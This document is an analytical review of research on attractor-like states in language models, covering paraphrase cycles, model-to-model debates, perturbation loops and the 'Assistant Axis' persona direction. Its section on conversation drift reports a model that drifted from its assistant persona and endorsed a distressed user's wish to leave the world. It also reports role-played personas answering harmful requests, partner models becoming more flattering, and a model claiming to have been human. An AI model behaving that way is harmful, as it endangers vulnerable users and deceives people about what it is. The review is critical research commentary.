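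The informal direction supports the first account, since a single vector from three languages worked in six others. The metaphor direction also supports it, since the version Chakrabarti and colleagues estimated from constructed sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the one from natural sentences. A consistent shift would also explain why a linear classifier can recognise dialect so easily.

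However, averaging many differences keeps only what they have in common. Suppose changing the style moves each text's state by a distance of 1, but the average of these shifts has a length of 0.3. The average shift then accounts for 9% of the squared movement, and the other 91% varies from text to text. Steering with the average could still work well, so a successful style vector shows only that the shifts have a common part, which may be small.

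A direct test of whether style adds to content needs two contents, each in two styles. Suppose a formal request to shut a window has the state (4, 1) and the casual version has (4, 3), so the style shift is (0, 2). If a formal request for a loan is at (1, 1), adding the same shift puts the predicted casual version at (1, 3). Finding it at (3, 0) instead would mean that style and content interact. Real sentences won't match the prediction exactly, so the error should be compared with the error for two equally formal paraphrases.

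The effect of opening words fits the switch account better, because one or two tokens nearly double Olmo's accuracy and a late insertion doesn't have the same effect as an early one. The separate clusters found earlier for sentences from two translation datasets also fit a switch, but a constant shift between two styles, with no intermediate styles, could produce them just as well.

As they stand, the steering results don't show whether the model becomes informal gradually or switches from a formal style to an informal one, because average formality can fall smoothly in either case. An average of 0.4 could mean that every completion scores 0.4, or that half score 0.7 and half score 0.1. Informality is a matter of degree if increasing α lowers all the scores together, but the model is switching if completions move one by one from the formal group to the informal group.

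The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. The dialect experiments measure a model while it reads a fixed text, where wording mostly seems to add a small, consistent shift. When the model writes, even a small shift can change its first word. The model then reads that word, which makes similar words more likely, and the text moves further towards one style with each sentence. A constant direction inside the model could therefore look like a switch in its answers.

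## Do long conversations settle into stable states, and what moves them?

When a language model keeps paraphrasing its own output, the text ends up alternating between two similar versions. Conversations between two models also drift towards each model's habits, but the evidence that they settle is weaker. Nearly all of these results come from studying the text that models write rather than their hidden states. The main study of hidden states in long conversations found that the latest message largely predicts a model's state. This could be an ordinary response to input, without any basin of attraction.

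### Paraphrasing a sentence fifteen times

Repeated paraphrasing is one of the simplest text loops. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing on 1,000 English sentences, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and six open models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

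To measure such cycles, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They scaled it so that 0 means identical texts and 1 means completely different ones. Their score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

2-periodicity = 1 − average edit distance between round i and round i − 2

GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone cannot identify a cycle. A grid of the distances between all rounds is better evidence, because it shows that even-numbered rounds resemble one another and so do odd-numbered ones.

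A two-step cycle makes sense for this task. Returning the text unchanged would not be a paraphrase, which rules out a fixed point, but if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model can alternate between them. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both that and the current one, a three-step cycle appeared. The task therefore seems to set the length of the cycle, while the model seems to cycle rather than keep producing new versions because it tends to reuse a few wordings.

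They found similar cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87, for polishing, clarifying, informal-to-formal style transfer and translating back and forth. (A cycle is no surprise in translation, where the instruction itself alternates.)

#### Trying to break the cycle

The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random each round, and when they alternated between four models. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, so the models seem to favor the same common wordings. A higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the differences between rounds, but the cycle persisted until the text turned into nonsense.

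Other changes weakened the cycle. The table gives the 2-periodicity scores for whole paragraphs.

| Change to the loop | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

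Even a score of 0.67 means that texts two rounds apart had an edit distance of only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

The cycle is strong partly because of how the experiment was designed. In each round, the model produced ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favours the same few wordings. Picking a candidate at random reduced the periodicity, and Wang and colleagues recommend this because it loses little meaning.

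These measurements are edit distances between texts and include no hidden states. They also do not show how large the basins of attraction are. Starting the paraphrasing loop from a formal and a casual version of the same sentence would show whether both end in the same pair of texts. If they did, paraphrasing would erase the difference in style.

### Two copies of a model talking to each other

Two models can form a text loop by answering each other. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss attractor", which Anthropic staff discuss in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025). After enough turns, two copies of Claude would drift into expressing gratitude and unity in ways that resembled Eastern mysticism.

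People have since posted many such conversations. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 forum post, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept revising a "Growth Contract" and asking each other for personal details that neither could supply. These transcripts are only illustrations. The person who ran the conversations explains in the comments that one striking ending, in which Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been human all along, occurred only once in a small number of runs.

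The endings also change between model versions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, second-hand notes on an Anthropic system card, reports the blissful ending in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from version 4.5 onwards. Many conversations between later versions shrank to single emojis.

The method a researcher uses to look for these states can also create them. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3 and asked after each one which part of it felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters. One commenter objected that a differently worded question might have produced different clusters, or none.

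### Debates between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The debaters were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Nemotron families (mixed play).

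Ko and Geiping used a separate small model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. These embeddings represent the finished texts, not the hidden states of the models that wrote them. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic from every response on that topic, so that they could plot debates on different topics on one map.

On this map, the self-play debates began in the same area and separated over the turns, with each model's debates moving toward a different region. They still separated by model when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, so the separate regions do not depend on arguing for a side. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and reached similar regions.

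The conference listing of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes these regions as specific to each model rather than to the topic. But subtracting the topic's average removes most of the topic's influence before the comparison is made. After the subtraction, each model still departs from the average in its own way, whatever the topic. This is closer to a constant shift in style than to a single region where all of a model's conversations end. The endpoints also don't show whether the debates had stopped moving by turn 20.

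#### A separation score that is always above 1

To show that the regions are distinct, Ko and Geiping calculated

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / average squared distance to the model's own centre

All eight models in this comparison scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that each region is separate from its nearest neighbour.

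The score can't fall below 1, however. It is the average squared distance between the points of two clouds, divided by the first cloud's spread. That average equals the first cloud's spread plus the second's, plus the squared distance between their centres, so it is never smaller than the first cloud's spread.

Two identical clouds score 2. If two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1, for instance, each cloud has a spread of 1, and the squared distances between their points (0, 4, 4 and 0) average 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the paths on the map and the repeated runs are better evidence for distinct regions than this score.

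#### Who pulls whom

Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner in mixed play. They drew a line from the model's self-play endpoint to its partner's. A model's pull is how far along this line it ended in the mixed debate, with 0 at its own endpoint and 1 at its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.27.

Some of this pull would appear even if the partners had no influence on each other, because runs of the same model vary. Suppose two models usually end 10 units apart, and each run ends 5 units from its model's usual endpoint in a random direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these deviations are nearly at right angles. The line to the partner starts where one self-play run ended, so it points partly back towards the model's own usual endpoint. A mixed debate without any influence would therefore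 give a pull of about 0.17. If the usual endpoints were only 5 units apart, the pull would be 0.33, which is more than Claude Haiku's average. Using a second self-play run in place of the mixed debate would measure this baseline.

The difference between two partners' pulls is more reliable, because the baselines cancel if both models vary by the same amount. Claude Haiku pulled its partner more than the partner pulled it in all five of its pairings, by 0.54 against Nemotron but only 0.04 against Qwen 3.5. The researchers list Grok and Qwen in both orders, and Qwen had the stronger pull by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.26.

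On average, the endpoints of two models were also 23.6% closer in mixed play than in self-play. The difference ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly farther apart for Grok and Gemini Flash. But two mixed-play responses from the same debate share its examples and phrases, while the self-play responses come from separate debates, so some of the closeness may reflect the content of a particular debate.

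Ko and Geiping also had another model rate traits of each response from 0 to 1. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did (0.33, with Qwen 3.5 next at 0.12). In mixed play, Haiku's partners did so more than they had in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering. These ratings don't depend on the map, so they are independent evidence that tone spreads from one model to another. Comments about the conversation may spread simply because they are hard to answer without discussing the conversation too.

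Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions, but Grok kept an extreme position throughout, even when its responses became similar to its opponent's on the map.

### How much text moves a loop to another state

In debates, a partner can influence a model, but the partner intervenes at every turn. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measures the effect of a single interruption. In the main experiments, Kaplanski ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops, inserted a passage at one step and recorded where each loop ended.

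When a model's output is fed back to it in a loop, the rule for building the next input matters as much as the model. An append loop adds each output to the text so far. A replace loop keeps only the latest output. A dialogue loop is an append loop in which the speakers alternate.

Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of each text and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. The clustering method returns 12 clusters whether or not the data contain 12 natural groups, so some borders may split a single continuous group. This may help explain why two uninterrupted runs of the same prompt, which differed only because the model chooses its words partly at random, ended in different clusters 35% of the time.

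The table shows what happened in the append loop after Kaplanski inserted text written to look like a natural continuation. The limited memory kept only the latest 12,000 characters.

| Memory | Outcome at the end of the run | Inserted tokens | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Different cluster from an uninterrupted run | 0 | 35% |
| Limited | Different cluster from an uninterrupted run | 40 | About 50% |
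| Limited | Different cluster from an uninterrupted run | 400 | About 67% |
| Limited | Jumped at the insertion and still outside the old cluster | 400 | 36% |
| Limited | Jumped at the insertion and still in the same new cluster | 400 | About 16% |
| Full | Jumped at the insertion and still outside the old cluster | 400 | About 50% |
| Full | Jumped at the insertion and still outside the old cluster | 1,500 | 75–80% |
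| Full | Jumped at the insertion and still in the same new cluster | 1,500 | 51% |

Forty tokens, or about two sentences, raise the share of runs that end in a different cluster by only 15 percentage points over the baseline. Off-topic text had almost no effect in the append loop. The baseline comparison has a weakness, because Kaplanski's formal definition compares each run with its own earlier cluster, while the 35% figure comes from comparing two separate runs.

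A lasting change requires more text and a longer memory. With limited memory, the inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. This is closer to the textbook test of an attractor, in which one pushes the system, removes the push and waits. Even 400 tokens moved the loop durably in only about a third of runs. With full memory, the passage stays in the model's input at every later step, so the push is never removed. A loop that stays in a new cluster may still be responding to the passage.

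Above 1,500 tokens, the share of full-memory runs that stayed in the same new cluster fell to 32% and then rose to 41%. When Kaplanski extended the runs by 50 steps, the dip mostly disappeared, so stopping the runs too early probably caused it.

#### When output replaces the context

In a replace loop, the model's output is the entire next state. The standard method overwrote that output with the inserted passage, so the insertion itself changed the loop's state. This is why replace loops at first seemed to switch almost every time.

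Kaplanski then showed the model the passage for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. Switching in replace loops dropped to between 12% and 32%. Overwriting the state instead of only showing the passage changed the switching rate by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace loops and by 14 to 34 points in append loops.

One dialogue loop ended in a different cluster 62% of the time after 5 tokens of off-topic text. Longer off-topic text raised this rate only slightly, so much of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

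These results are again about text. Kaplanski calls the states "attractor-like" and warns that they do not prove the model has attractors inside it. GPT-4.1 nano gave similar results, but both models come from OpenAI.

### Finding the Assistant in the hidden states

To see what happens inside a model during a conversation, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how closely it keeps to the helpful assistant character it learns in chat training. Their paper, *The Assistant Axis*, covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

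Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model classified each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. They kept the responses that played the role fully or partly and averaged the middle layer's hidden states over all the response tokens. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model played it fully in some responses and partly in others.

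The first principal component of these vectors, the direction along which they varied most, ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in a very similar order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The model's default character was almost at the professional end.

They then defined the axis directly:

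Assistant Axis = average state of the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component. A response's position is the projection of its average hidden state onto the axis, and responses with higher positions are more Assistant-like.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding it to the hidden states or subtracting it. Moving the states away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human name or an invented past. Pushing them strongly in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Moving the states towards the Assistant made harmful responses rarer when a prompt told the model to play a harmful character.

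The axis may partly measure register. A bard and a consultant differ in writing style as well as character, and an average over all response tokens includes both differences. To separate them, a researcher could ask the default Assistant for a poem and the bard for plain instructions. If position on the axis followed writing style, the bard's instructions would be more Assistant-like than the Assistant's poem.

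### Drift in four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then tracked this position through conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Other language models played the users. They ran 100 conversations on each topic for every pairing of a tested model with a simulated user.

The position drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the usual range for the Assistant. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may write differently than the simulated users.

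Practical questions, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept the position high. It dropped after emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Several of these kinds of messages differ in tone as well as subject, so the experiment doesn't show which matters.

Drift can have serious consequences. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted away from the Assistant and ended up endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position. If the position fell below it, they changed the state:

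new state = old state + (minimum − position) × axis direction

Here the axis direction has length 1. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units along the axis and leaves everything else unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on tests of ability. This shows that the position affects what a model writes but, as with other steering, it doesn't show that the model would have returned without help.

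### A basin or a response to the latest message?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the latest user message predicts the language model's position, by fitting a linear model to embeddings of about 15,000 messages. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. They conclude that the language model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

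A model with no memory of its earlier position could produce these figures. Suppose its position is always 10 after a coding question and 2 after an emotional message. The latest message then predicts the position perfectly but predicts the change in position poorly, because an emotional message changes the position by −8 if the previous message was about code and by 0 if the previous message was also emotional.

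A model with some memory could fit these figures as well. Suppose each response lands halfway between the previous position and the value that the new message pushes it toward. After many emotional messages in a row, the position would still be close to 2. Lu and colleagues did not include the previous position in their linear model, so the figures can't be used to determine whether it affects the next one. The messages also differ between kinds of conversation, so much of the model's predictive accuracy may come from distinguishing therapy from coding.

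Changing the subject shows the difference between the two models. After a long emotional conversation, a single practical question should move the memoryless model from 2 to 10. The other model would move gradually with repeated practical questions, to 6, then 8, then 9.

One example looks more like the gradual version. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which put it far from the Assistant. Ordinary how-to questions then moved it back into the usual range over several turns. After that, Qwen refused a harmful request in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered such requests earlier. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

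It is weak evidence, because how-to questions tend to produce a high position wherever the model starts. In both toy cases, the messages determine the final position. If the Assistant were an attractor, the model would return to it even after messages that push towards neither end of the axis. To test this fairly, a researcher could add the same neutral messages to a therapy-like conversation and a coding conversation, then check whether the two positions converge on the Assistant's usual range. Since the earlier text stays in the context, the researcher would also need to repeat the test with that text removed.

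### The claim that recursive prompts create an identity

Camlin (2025), in *Consciousness in AI*, makes the much stronger claim that repeatedly confronting a model with contradictions over a long conversation makes its hidden state settle into an attractor. Camlin calls this a stable identity and a form of "functional consciousness".

The theory describes the state after each turn as

new state = f(old state, message) + noise

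Camlin calls the distance between successive states "epistemic tension". Camlin's proof that the state converges assumes that the update function f eventually becomes a contraction, which is already most of the conclusion. No measurement tests whether a transformer satisfies this assumption.

Even under a contraction, the state keeps moving if the messages keep changing. Take the rule x → 0.5x + m, where m stands for the message, and let m alternate between 0 and 3. From any starting value, x ends up alternating between 2 and 4. The effect of the starting value fades, and the state then depends only on the messages. This fits poorly with another of Camlin's assumptions, that a model's identity is not a function of its input. In an ordinary transformer, the text in the context and the model's weights fully determine the hidden states.

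The experimental evidence is two plots from TinyLlama, a small open model. One shows a path of hidden states at turn 7 in two principal components, which Camlin interprets as contraction onto a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The other shows the size of the steps over time.

Two dimensions are too few to identify a torus, since many different shapes look the same when projected onto a plane. A curved path in this kind of plot is not surprising either, because even a random walk in many dimensions traces a smooth curve when plotted in its own first two principal components. The second plot suggests that the state did not settle at a fixed point, since Camlin describes the steps as "bounded" and "non-decaying", meaning that the state kept moving by similar amounts. That could fit motion around a cycle, but also the ordinary zigzag of hidden states from one token to the next.

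Camlin does not report the prompts, the layer, the pooling method or the number of runs. The paper also does not include an ordinary conversation of the same length for comparison, so readers cannot tell what the recursive prompts contributed. Vasilenko's study of identity documents included control comparisons and claimed only that paraphrases of one document form a cluster.

Camlin's conclusion about consciousness comes from defining it as the stabilisation of an internal state through repeated updates, which Camlin says does not mean subjective awareness. A room with a thermostat also returns to a stable temperature through repeated updates. Even if better experiments found an attractor in TinyLlama, they would show that its hidden states stabilise, but not whether the model has any experience.
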